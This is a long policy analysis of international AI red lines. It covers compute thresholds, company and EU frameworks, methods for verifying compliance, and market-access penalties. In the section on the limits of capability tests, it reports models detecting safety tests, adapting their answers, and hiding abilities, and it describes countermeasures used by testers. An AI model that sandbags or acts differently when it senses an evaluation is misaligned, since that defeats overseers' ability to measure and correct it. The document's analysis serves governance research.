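Governments made their most important attempt to agree on shared thresholds in Seoul in May 2024, but the thresholds that ministers promised there never appeared. The companies' pledge at the same summit had more effect. Each company promised to publish a framework that set its own thresholds and explained what it would do if a model reached them. Each also promised to assess models before release and, where appropriate, before and during training, and not to develop or release a model whose risks it could not keep below the thresholds. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are among the companies with such frameworks. But under the Seoul text, each company could decide which abilities to measure and what level was unacceptable.

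AI companies set different thresholds for self-improvement. OpenAI's highest threshold is a superhuman research agent, or a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's is a doubling of the pace of progress. A company whose pace had tripled would have crossed Anthropic's threshold but remained well short of OpenAI's threshold for speed. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework includes a level at which a model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost. A model could reach that level before the company's overall pace of progress changed.

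The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turned some of these promises into a procedure. The Code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act's binding duties, which are a condition of selling in the EU. It names loss of control as one of four risks that every signatory must examine, and lists self-improvement and automated AI research among the relevant capabilities. Signatories must define criteria for acceptable risk, test with state-of-the-art methods and normally bring in independent evaluators. They must also try to prevent a model from hiding its abilities during tests. The Code specifies testing in far more detail than the Seoul commitments did, but the developer still chooses what level of capability is unacceptable.

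China's closest equivalent is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025. Its red lines mark intolerable risk, and its yellow lines give early warning. A developer considers where a model would operate, who or what might cause harm, and which capabilities would make the harm possible. A model below the yellow line can go into routine use, while one between the lines needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model crosses the red line, the developer must suspend development or deployment. The framework specifies the consequences of crossing a line better than most Western frameworks do. However, it describes many of the lines in words instead of setting numerical thresholds, and no regulator is obliged to apply them.

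The Athens participants supported mandatory independent tests before release, and they discussed licensed certifiers who would check models against risk levels set by governments. A developer that failed could lose its operating licence. But the participants did not try to write a full standard. They left the thresholds for loss of control "yet to be defined", and they noted that any limit on a continuous process such as self-improvement would look arbitrary.

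| Detail | Seoul company commitments | Company frameworks | EU Code | Shanghai–Concordia framework | Athens Roundtable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | Frontier models or systems | The company's own models | General-purpose models with systemic risk | General-purpose models | Blank |
| Act or ability | Company decides | Speeding up or automating AI research | Loss of control, including self-improvement | Loss of control, among other risks | Real-time updates to a model's own weights |
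| Threshold | Company decides | Yes, but they differ | Developer decides | Yes, mostly in words | Blank |
| Test | Company decides | Company decides | State-of-the-art methods | Suggested methods | Blank for self-improvement |
| Testers' effort | Blank | Varies | State of the art | General guidance | Blank |
| Who tests | Company, with outsiders as appropriate | Mostly the company | Developer and usually outsiders | Mostly the developer | Independent third parties |
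| When | Before release, sometimes earlier | Varies | Before release and afterwards | Throughout a model's life | Before release |
| Exceptions | Adequate safeguards | Adequate safeguards | Risk acceptable after safeguards | Controlled release below the red line | Blank |
| After a breach | No development or release if safeguards fail | Safeguards or a halt | No release; fines possible under the AI Act | Suspension | Possible loss of licence |
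| Who revises | Company | Company | Developer, under EU supervision | The framework's publishers | Blank |

The most exact thresholds are in documents that companies wrote for themselves and can change. The EU has the strongest procedure but no common threshold to apply it to. Neither the companies nor the EU define the "explicit human approval" that separates ordinary AI research from the kind the Beijing line bans.

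### Why compute thresholds are convenient and why they age

Most treaty proposals start with training compute because capability is hard to define. Developers can estimate compute in advance, chips are physical objects from a small number of suppliers, and more compute has tended to produce more capable models. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes compute as an "initial filter". A model above the threshold gets a closer inspection to determine whether it is dangerous.

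Even so, the thresholds in the proposals they review differ by a factor of 10,000. Miotti and Wasil, who drafted a treaty to cap compute worldwide, would begin regulation at 10²¹ operations. Bilge's treaty would begin at 10²³, the jurisdictional certification scheme of Trager and colleagues at 10²⁴, and the campaign group PauseAI's plan at 10²⁵. Miotti and Wasil would also allow only an international consortium to develop models above 10²⁴, and Bilge would ban all models above 2.5 × 10²⁵. For comparison, training OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations in 2020.

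National and regional laws set thresholds at or above the top of that range. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which impose safety duties on frontier developers, set the threshold at 10²⁶.

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. The method, as the research group Epoch AI explains it, places models on a common scale of capability, adds data on how much compute each one used, and estimates statistically how much of the improvement came from compute and how much from better software. At sixfold a year, a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need 10²⁵ in about 15 months, and less than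 a two-hundredth of the original amount after three years.

In December 2026, Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan, who is also its chief science officer, and Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, in many cases considerably fewer. According to 机器之心, these included some models that had advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10²⁶. Compute remains essential for experiments and for generating data, but the size of a single run is becoming a weaker guide to the resulting model.

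A reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the disclosure covers most of the year's Claude models, so the largest may still be above the line. The post itself called the news very bad for international agreements that rely on checking compute. That seems right for a fixed limit of 10²⁶, but less so for the treaty proposals, whose thresholds are 10 to 100,000 times lower.

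Lowering the threshold creates problems of its own. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), another Chinese news report, relates that McCandlish said reliance on 10²⁶ alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the investor David Sacks objected to the 10²⁵ threshold in a draft bill by Anthropic because it would eventually cover much smaller start-ups. Both are probably right. At the rate Ho and colleagues found, a tenfold cut restores the threshold's original reach for only a little over a year, and each further cut covers more developers who are far from the frontier.

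Regular revision of the threshold would help. Miotti and Wasil want treaty members to review it at least once a year in Geneva, and other researchers have suggested every couple of months. Few diplomatic bodies work that fast. A technical committee would be quicker, but states would then have to accept limits on their industries set by people they could not overrule.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training (lower is better). Developers would not cross each limit until they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more compute, so it avoids the main weakness of compute thresholds, which is that they miss improvements in algorithms.

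Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, objected that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks and receive rewards. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score on Anthropic's capability index (137 against 149). A limit set between the two loss figures would have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. A developer could also deliberately make its loss look worse at almost no cost, because customers do not pay for a low loss.

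Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores taken after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI research is done by AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing the last of these, along with figures on oversight and on how the company divides its compute. Several measures are harder to game than one, but regulators would have to agree on how to weigh disputed capability tests, which is the problem that using compute was supposed to avoid.

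### The limits of capability tests

Scholefield and colleagues describe capability testing as an immature science. A small change in a prompt's wording can significantly alter a score, and testers cannot foresee every dangerous ability. The UK's AI testing institute has warned that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

A high score can also overstate the danger. Righetti, as summarised by Scholefield and colleagues, argues that a model that can answer questions about biology may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. A model that fails such a test is probably safe in that respect. Righetti would therefore design tests that would convince policymakers, such as a randomised trial in which non-experts attempt the dangerous task.

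This reasoning depends on the model doing its best. A model that recognises a test and hides its ability would fail despite having that ability. OpenAI has found that its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to a news feed, AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety*. In Anthropic's latest results, which cover four recent Claude models, the larger models misbehaved less in automated audits, and the score fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. But Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it might be under test. Kaplan acknowledged that the evidence was preliminary. The score alone doesn't show whether the larger model behaves better or is better at noticing the audit.

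Testers can partly get round this by training a model to succeed at the banned task and seeing whether its score jumps, disguising tests as ordinary work, or reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The last method may be getting weaker. 机器之心, in its account of Kaplan's article, reports that the written reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has become somewhat harder to read, and that one of Anthropic's recent models controls its reasoning on request better than earlier ones did.

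A red line would have to specify who bears the burden of proof, because that decides the result when tests are inconclusive. An unclear test of whether a model can improve itself leaves the model in use if a regulator has to prove that it can, but keeps it out of use if the developer has to prove that it cannot. The Beijing signatories put the burden on developers, and so do Miotti and Wasil. That is the safer choice when the harm would be irreversible, but current tests cannot show with confidence that an ability is absent, so a strict reading might prohibit every frontier model.

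### Is a vague red line worth drawing?

Supporters of red lines often accept that the first version will be vague. Athens participants widely agreed that serious work on enforcement could begin only after governments had set the lines and some basic commitments. This order is practical because testing institutes and standards bodies need to know which abilities matter before they spend years learning to measure them. Broad wording also stays useful for longer. The Beijing line on self-improvement still makes sense after nearly three years, while the threshold of 10²⁶ operations already fails to cover some leading models.

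But many participants at the same meeting warned that red lines could remain purely symbolic without technical means to verify them. Vague wording can also hide a disagreement until it is hard to resolve. Two governments could both promise to prevent self-improvement without human approval, one meaning full automation and the other any doubling in the pace of research. They might discover the difference only when a company in one country had crossed the stricter line and investors, engineers and perhaps an army depended on the result.

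Specialists have not resolved that disagreement either. CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), released during the UN General Assembly in September, urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, which is writing guidance for developers, describes broad agreement that self-improving systems need a new kind of oversight but "no consensus on what that should look like".

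The two promises made at Seoul, one by companies and one by ministers, both left the thresholds undefined. Each company had to set its own, and several did, though inconsistently. The ministers had to set theirs together, but they gave no institution the job of writing a draft. This suggests that a vague red line could be a useful first step if it named who must supply the missing details, set a deadline, and included a rule to apply in the meantime. Otherwise, governments could sign it without ever settling what it prohibits.

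## Could states check that others were complying?

States could already detect some breaches of a cap on very large training runs, but they do not yet have a reliable way to check what a rival's data centres are computing. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) rates rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. Governments would have to spend those years building the equipment, and then let foreigners get close to some of their most valuable secrets.

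### What a verifier would need to know

If two rival states agreed to cap the size of training runs, each would need to know where the other's AI chips were and whether any group of those chips had performed more than the permitted number of operations on one model. Neither check would require evaluating the model itself. A large run leaves physical traces because it occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months.

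A duty to test models before release is harder to check. The verifier has to know that the developer released the same model that the testers examined, without retraining it in between. The test must also be good enough to find the danger, and current tests often are not. If the duty covers use inside the company, the verifier also has to know about models that are never released.

A ban on a behaviour, such as self-replication without approval, is the hardest to check. The verifier would need to know what every copy of every capable model was doing at all times. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) points out that this requires monitoring all inference, which is the running of a trained model to produce answers or actions. A forbidden act might take only minutes on a handful of chips, far less computing than a forbidden training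 run, which might take months on thousands of chips. Some copies of open-weight models will also run on computers that no government tracks.

Most of the Beijing red lines are therefore among the hardest kinds of rule to verify. A compute cap is easier to check, but it is only a proxy for those rules, and it becomes outdated as developers learn to train models with less compute.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the verifier's work into confirming that declared computing matches what its operator reports and that there is no undeclared computing. It proposes six largely independent layers of checks because every method has gaps.

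| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | Secrets it exposes | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips | Missing or diverted chips | What the chips compute | Who owns chips, and where | Possible now for new chips |
| Satellites and power records | Large data centres | Small or disguised sites | Sites and electricity use | Available |
| Inspections | False chip counts at known sites | Unknown sites; software | Layout and security of a site | Available |
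| Records of training runs | False descriptions of declared work | Work left out of the records | Code, data and models, unless protected | Needs development |
| Features built into chips | A chip's location, software and activity | Older or compromised chips | Potentially everything on the chip | Some exist; new ones need years |
| Network taps and power sensors | Activity that does not match declarations | Computing elsewhere | Data traffic or power patterns | Small pilots |
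| Supervised model tests | Known dangerous abilities | Hidden abilities; undeclared models | Model weights and test questions | Not yet secure against states |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret sites and false records | Projects with few, loyal staff | Whatever the staff know | Available |
| National intelligence | Potentially any breach | Unpredictable | The target's secrets; the agency's sources if it shares proof | Available |

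### Finding chips and data centres

AI chips are easier to track than most goods because so few companies can make them. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) estimates that one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. Inspectors at its factories could record each new chip and follow it to a declared data centre.

Chips already in use are a bigger problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to the company that owns them. It identified the buildings that house just 15% of the total, though it looked only for large facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for.

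A state can also search for data centres by satellite, without anyone's permission. Large ones have distinctive cooling equipment. One automated classifier found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts, the power used by about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but missed all four below that size. A site with 1,000 chips has chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. The 10-megawatt figure comes from one public study, so intelligence agencies may do better. But a state could disguise a site, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

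Even a perfect register of chips would not show whether a chip in its licensed building was being used for a forbidden training run. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, separates checks on where exported chips are from checks on who uses them and for what.

### Seeing what the chips compute

Inspectors could start work immediately. In the basic form of inspection that Scher and Thiergart describe, they would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. Arms control offers precedents. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), which studies nuclear disarmament at Uppsala University, notes that Soviet inspectors monitored a plant in Utah under a 1987 missile treaty. It also says that the International Atomic Energy Agency now carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than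 1,300 facilities. But inspectors can tell a missile from other freight by sight, whereas a rack of chips looks the same whether it is training a banned model or answering customers' questions.

Inspectors would therefore need records of what the chips had done. In a method called compute accounting, the operator logs every job, and the verifier re-runs a sample to see whether it produces the recorded results. The verifier then adds up the chip-hours, and the operator passes if the unexplained ones are too few for a forbidden run. The verifier has to re-run the sample on computers that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

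Chips themselves could supply better evidence. Some already offer confidential computing, which lets two parties run code they have both approved without either seeing the other's data. Future chips could also show roughly where they are by how quickly they respond to servers at known locations, since a distant chip cannot respond as fast as a near one. But China, for example, would have to trust features in American-designed chips, and Harack and colleagues note that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

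Devices outside the chip avoid much of this problem. They do not need the most advanced manufacturing, so rivals could build them together. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would capture a cluster's network traffic for verifiers to examine later. The design does not address clusters a state has not declared.

Sensors can also measure the electric current that a chip draws. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded this current during permitted work and built a monitor to flag anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained prohibited training, even when Kimpson used five strategies to disguise the training. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, separate monitors on 10,000 chips would raise about 27,000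 false alarms a day, although one alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably. A more serious weakness is that if the operator secretly trains a model during the initial recording, the monitor can miss later training without any sign of trouble.

Engineers are now testing such equipment on real hardware. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the firm's pilot, which re-runs computations and taps the network on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, operates a testbed in which a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the failures as well as the successes. Wasil and colleagues (2024) had called for such exercises in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. The tests so far cover only a few racks, far fewer than in a data centre with tens of thousands of chips.

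Checking that chips were doing no training at all would be simpler. Scher and Thiergart suggest putting chips in groups of 128, with fast connections within each group but a very slow connection to the outside. The groups could still send out text, but they could not efficiently exchange the much larger updates that a training run across many groups requires. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, sees growing interest in inference-only checks but warns against relying on them. They suit a complete pause on training, while a cap that allows some training needs more demanding checks. The rule that states can verify soonest might therefore be stricter than the one they want.

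### Testing a rival's model without stealing it

The more an inspector can see, the more an inspector can steal. Access to a model's weights would be enough to copy it. The inspectors have secrets too, because a developer that saw their test questions could train its model to pass. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff and propose a way to reduce it:

1. Equipment in the developer's data centre produces a cryptographic commitment, a short string that fixes the contents of the model, code and data without revealing them.
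2. The developer sends the encrypted model to a neutral data centre that both states have helped to build and secure.
3. Computers there confirm that the model matches the commitment.
4. They run the verifier's secret tests and release only the results.

If everything works, the verifier learns only whether the model passed. But the neutral data centre would be a very valuable target for spies, since one flaw could expose both countries' best models. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state. Encryption also couldn't stop a model from hiding its abilities. For AI in weapons, where secrecy matters most, Harack and colleagues expect only limited verification even after five years of work.

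Another method could show that a developer is still using the model that passed. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system for proving mathematically that a particular model produced a particular answer. A regulator could use such proofs to confirm that customers were getting the tested version. The proofs would not reveal a different model that the developer kept private.

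In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), American, Chinese and other specialists examine verification based on oversight, mathematical proof and infrastructure. They conclude that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding ones acceptable to both countries will take more testing and the involvement of public authorities.

### Whistleblowers and intelligence

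A large secret project depends on many people staying silent. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, and they suggest interviewing staff as a separate check. Both could reveal a hidden site or a false record that no sensor would catch. They would work less well if few people knew about the project, or if those who knew were loyal or afraid. A state could therefore weaken both checks by keeping a project small or punishing anyone who talked.

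Intelligence agencies can check a government's declarations without its consent by comparing them with intercepted messages, purchases and reports from agents. But other countries would find it hard to check the evidence, and publishing it might expose the source. Official contacts are no substitute for this intelligence. In September, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported an incident channel between the two countries. The channel can carry warnings, but it does not let either side inspect the other.

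### How large a run would an inspector notice?

Consider a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. Suppose it achieves 40% of that in practice, or 4 × 10¹⁴. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so the run needs:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

A developer with 30,000 chips would finish in about 96 days and use roughly 30 megawatts. If all the chips were in one place, satellite images would probably reveal the building. An inspector could then ask for records to explain the three months of work.

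Now suppose the developer splits the run among six sites with 5,000 chips each. Each site uses about 5 megawatts, below the size at which the satellite classifier worked. If coordination over long distances wasted a fifth of the chips' time, the run would take 120 days instead of 96. An inspector who visited one site would see only a sixth of the run, well under the cap. To find the breach, inspectors would have to compare records from all six.

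Splitting the run does not reduce the number of chips, so a complete register would still show all 30,000. This is why Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret buildings. But 30,000 is only 3% of the million or so chips that Koopmanschap and Barten think might remain unaccounted for.

More efficient training shrinks the chip count as well. If efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, the same capability will need far fewer H100s for the same 96 days:

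| Years from now | Operations needed | Chips needed | Power | Share of a declared fleet of 300,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 30,000 | 30 MW | 10% |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5,000 | 5 MW | 1.7% |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 830 | 0.8 MW | 0.3% |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 140 | 0.14 MW | 0.05% |

The share of the fleet that the run uses matters if a state hides the run inside data centres it has declared. To rule out the run today, records for a fleet of 300,000 chips would have to account for more than 90% of the chips' time. In two years they would have to account for more than 99.7%, and ordinary faults and idle time could easily hide a run that small.

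States could lower the cap to keep up, but they would then have to find smaller projects. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict training. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, its ban starts at 10²⁴ operations. On the assumptions above, 1,000 H100s could perform that many in 29 days, using about 1 megawatt. Satellites would be of little help in finding a project that small, so the agreement would depend on knowing where the chips were.

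### How long would it take, and what would it cost?

Inspections need people and permission more than new technology. Devices outside the chip seem likely to take longer to design, build and deploy than the several months of focused effort that Harack and colleagues think might be enough. Scher and Thiergart allow up to two years just to design and test one secure processor that operators could add to existing chips, and Baker and colleagues list unsolved problems in analysing the data from taps and sensors. New features inside chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's computing power.

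The cost of verification is harder to estimate because it depends on how small a project the verifier has to find. According to a 2023 estimate cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, there are between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts. The upper figure is about the number of facilities the atomic energy agency covers. The same estimate gives 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, or roughly 8 to 23 times the agency's total. Many of these contain no AI chips, but inspectors would have to confirm that. Operators would also face slower computing, delays and extra security.

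### Must verification come before an agreement?

Some specialists think states could begin checking compliance using existing methods. Scher and Thiergart expect that governments could verify many agreements even if they needed them very soon, because giving inspectors more access can make up for missing technology. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if inspectors cannot tell what a data centre is doing, its operator can, as a last resort, switch it off and let them confirm that it stays off. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) also argue that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

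Others think any serious limit requires better tools for checking compliance. Baker and colleagues argue that a state may refuse to restrain itself if a rival could cheat unnoticed. They expect that states will be able to get around the chip-based and device-based checks until research makes substantial progress. Amodo, which builds such devices and so has a stake in the debate, reports that leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools for pacing automated AI development.

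The two sides differ mainly over what governments would tolerate in the meantime. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026), a blog post whose writer disclaims expertise, argues that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that the new tools would allow the data centres to reopen. Present methods may therefore be good enough for an emergency, when governments would accept enormous costs, but not for a cap that leaves a profitable industry running.

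A modest agreement would be easier. States could declare their largest data centres, register new chips and admit inspectors to count them. These steps would not rule out a secret project, but they would reduce the supply of untracked chips and create the records that a stricter cap would need. Every year of delay adds to the chips that inspectors would later have to find. The lack of mature technology helps explain why states have no strict, verified cap on training, but not why they have yet to agree on these simpler steps.

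## How would conditional market access work, and where would it break?

Under conditional market access, a country that broke an agreement would lose foreign customers, access to advanced chips, or both. Without such a penalty, catching a violation would change little. The threat would work best against a country that sells a lot of AI abroad and gains little by ignoring the limits, and least against one that gives its models away or uses its best systems only domestically.

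### From a written standard to a closed market

The fullest design is about seven months older than the Beijing statement. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would audit governments, much as international bodies already audit how countries oversee airlines and shipping. The scheme would run as follows:

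1. The IAIO agrees minimum rules with national regulators and companies. In one version, each country would license models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, companies that train above a set amount of compute, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.
2. Each country writes the rules into its own law, and its own regulator applies them. A developer must describe its training method, data and hardware before it starts. A data centre must account for its chips and turn away unlicensed developers.
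3. IAIO auditors examine the country's laws and its ability to enforce them.
4. The IAIO certifies the country if it passes.
5. Certified countries ban imports of AI products unless every country in the supply chain has a certificate.
6. They can also stop exporting chips, models and other AI inputs to countries without one.

A country too small to build its own regulator could ask the IAIO to inspect its companies, though it would still have to punish offenders itself. The large AI powers could keep foreign inspectors out of their companies, because the IAIO would audit their regulators and only those regulators would audit the developers. Trager and colleagues chose this arrangement partly to protect trade secrets.

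The bans would be national laws, so the IAIO would need no power to punish anyone. But a government that closes its market also hurts its own buyers, so each member would be tempted to leave enforcement to the others. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, would therefore make the import ban a condition of certification. A member that kept buying from an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate, which would make enforcement the default. The drawback, according to the longer report, is that the departure of one key market could set off others until little of the agreement survived.

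Trager and colleagues wanted a summit to start the process and governments to settle the organisation's structure within six months. No government has taken this up. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which several of the same researchers helped to write, lists getting states to take part as a key challenge for any international AI standards body.

### Withholding only the chips

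*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a narrower penalty. An International AI Agency would set safeguards for frontier AI and check that countries followed them. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. The agency would monitor individual companies and data centres, and might eventually inspect them itself, whereas the IAIO would normally check only their regulators.

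Members would introduce the plan gradually. They would first give each chip an identity number and enter it in a registry, then audit the chain of owners, and then require security features in the hardware. They would withhold chips from countries outside the agreement only after completing these steps.

Chips suit this purpose better than software because few companies can make them and they go out of date too quickly to stockpile. A handful of governments could therefore run the agreement without waiting for a global consensus. Belfield also cites an estimate that the most advanced AI chips make up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, so a ban would leave nearly all the electronics trade unaffected.

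A chip ban can also deter some countries that an import ban cannot. A country with no AI industry might invite foreign developers to train models there under weak rules, becoming what Belfield calls a "compute haven", by analogy with a tax haven. Closed foreign markets would not worry its government at first, because it has no AI exports to lose, but it can't attract developers without chips.

The obvious weakness is smuggling. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter, reported trade data suggesting that smugglers had moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. Belfield accepts that a ban would encourage smuggling, domestic chip industries and more efficient algorithms, but replies that existing export controls already encourage all three. The larger difficulty is that Belfield openly assumes growing compute will continue to drive AI progress. If algorithmic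 efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated in late 2025, a country cut off today can do more each year with the chips it already has. Denying it new chips would slow its progress, perhaps by a lot, but would not stop it.

### When would a country join?

Suppose a country's developers earn 100 a year, including 40 from customers in member countries. Complying with the standard would cost them 10. Ignoring the limit is worth *g* to the state, perhaps in faster growth or military strength.

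If the country joins, it keeps all its sales and pays 10 for compliance, which leaves 90. If it stays out, it loses 40 in sales, keeps the 60 it earns elsewhere, and gains *g*. It therefore joins only if 90 is more than 60 + *g*, which means *g* must be below 30.

If member markets instead bring in only 5, joining still leaves 90, but staying out leaves 95 even before the state counts *g*. The threat fails whatever *g* is, because compliance alone costs more than the lost sales.

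Small changes in the assumptions matter a good deal:

| Situation | Expected loss from staying out | The country joins if *g* is below |
|---|---|---|
| Members buy 40 | 40 | 30 |
| Members buy 40, but developers find other customers for half of it | 20 | 10 |
| Members buy 40, but there is an even chance that they back down | 20 | 10 |
| Members buy 5 | 5 | It never joins |
| Members buy 5, but also withhold chips worth 25 to the country | 30 | 20 |

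Halving the expected loss cuts the tolerable *g* by two-thirds, because the cost of compliance is subtracted from that loss first. The scheme is therefore hardest in its early days, when a few small founding members might together buy only 5 and persuade nobody. With several large markets included, the club might buy 40. Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest starting with "just a few major players", and the arithmetic supports this as long as those players buy a lot.

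The country could also join and cheat. Suppose it can fake compliance at no cost, and auditors catch it with probability *p*. Honest membership still leaves 90, while cheating yields 100 + *g*, minus an expected penalty of 40*p*. Honesty is better only if 40*p* is more than 10 + *g*. If auditors catch three cheats in four, *g* must be below 20. If they catch half, it must be below 10, and if they catch only a quarter, cheating is at least as good as honesty for every value of *g*. Unless verification is good, a market large enough to persuade a country to join may therefore be too small to deter it from cheating.

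Revenue is a crude measure of what is at stake, because profits are smaller than sales and a government may care more about jobs or votes than about either. The biggest uncertainty is *g*. A government that expects advanced AI to decide wars could value its freedom at more than the entire 100, and then no trade penalty of this kind would be enough.

### What the ban would cost the members

The outsider also has to believe that members will carry out their threat to exclude it. That depends on how much they would lose by doing so, which could be a lot if the outsider makes good, cheap models.

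If China had no certificate, a company that used Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, would have to switch to another model. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists its price as $2 per million tokens (the small units in which models process text) for input and $10 for output. That is half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. On the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Kimi scored 55 and Opus 58. A company that spent $1 million a year on Kimi would pay about $2 million to process the same volume of text with Opus. But OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol costs the same as Kimi, so the company would lose little by switching to Sol if Sol could do its work equally well.

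The country in the earlier example sells 40 to members. If substitutes cost a quarter more, a ban costs members' buyers an extra 10 a year and the country 40, so the threat is fairly cheap to carry out. If substitutes cost twice as much, the buyers lose 40, as much as the country does. Members would then carry out the threat only if they thought the red line was worth at least that much to them, and the outsider would have good reason to doubt it.

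Hospitals, start-ups and other users would pay higher prices under a ban, and some of the extra money would go to AI developers in member countries. Those developers would probably lobby for it. This could make the ban easier to pass but would also give outsiders grounds to call the safety standard protectionism.

Some member companies would also lose sales. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that Moonshot had to stop taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling the earlier Kimi K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computers. Moonshot then planned to release the weights, which would let other organisations host and modify the model. Any cloud company in a member country that built a business on hosting and modifying the model would have to close that business. Under a chip ban, members' chipmakers would lose customers too.

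### Open-weight models cross no customs post

People in a member country can download an open-weight model, so customs has no shipment to stop and there is often no payment to trace. Members could ban their cloud companies from hosting the model and their businesses from using it. Banks and hospitals would mostly obey, but a criminal with a private copy would not.

Someone who relied on open-weight models would not be far behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days the best of these trail the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using its own capability index, found an average gap of four months in early 2026.

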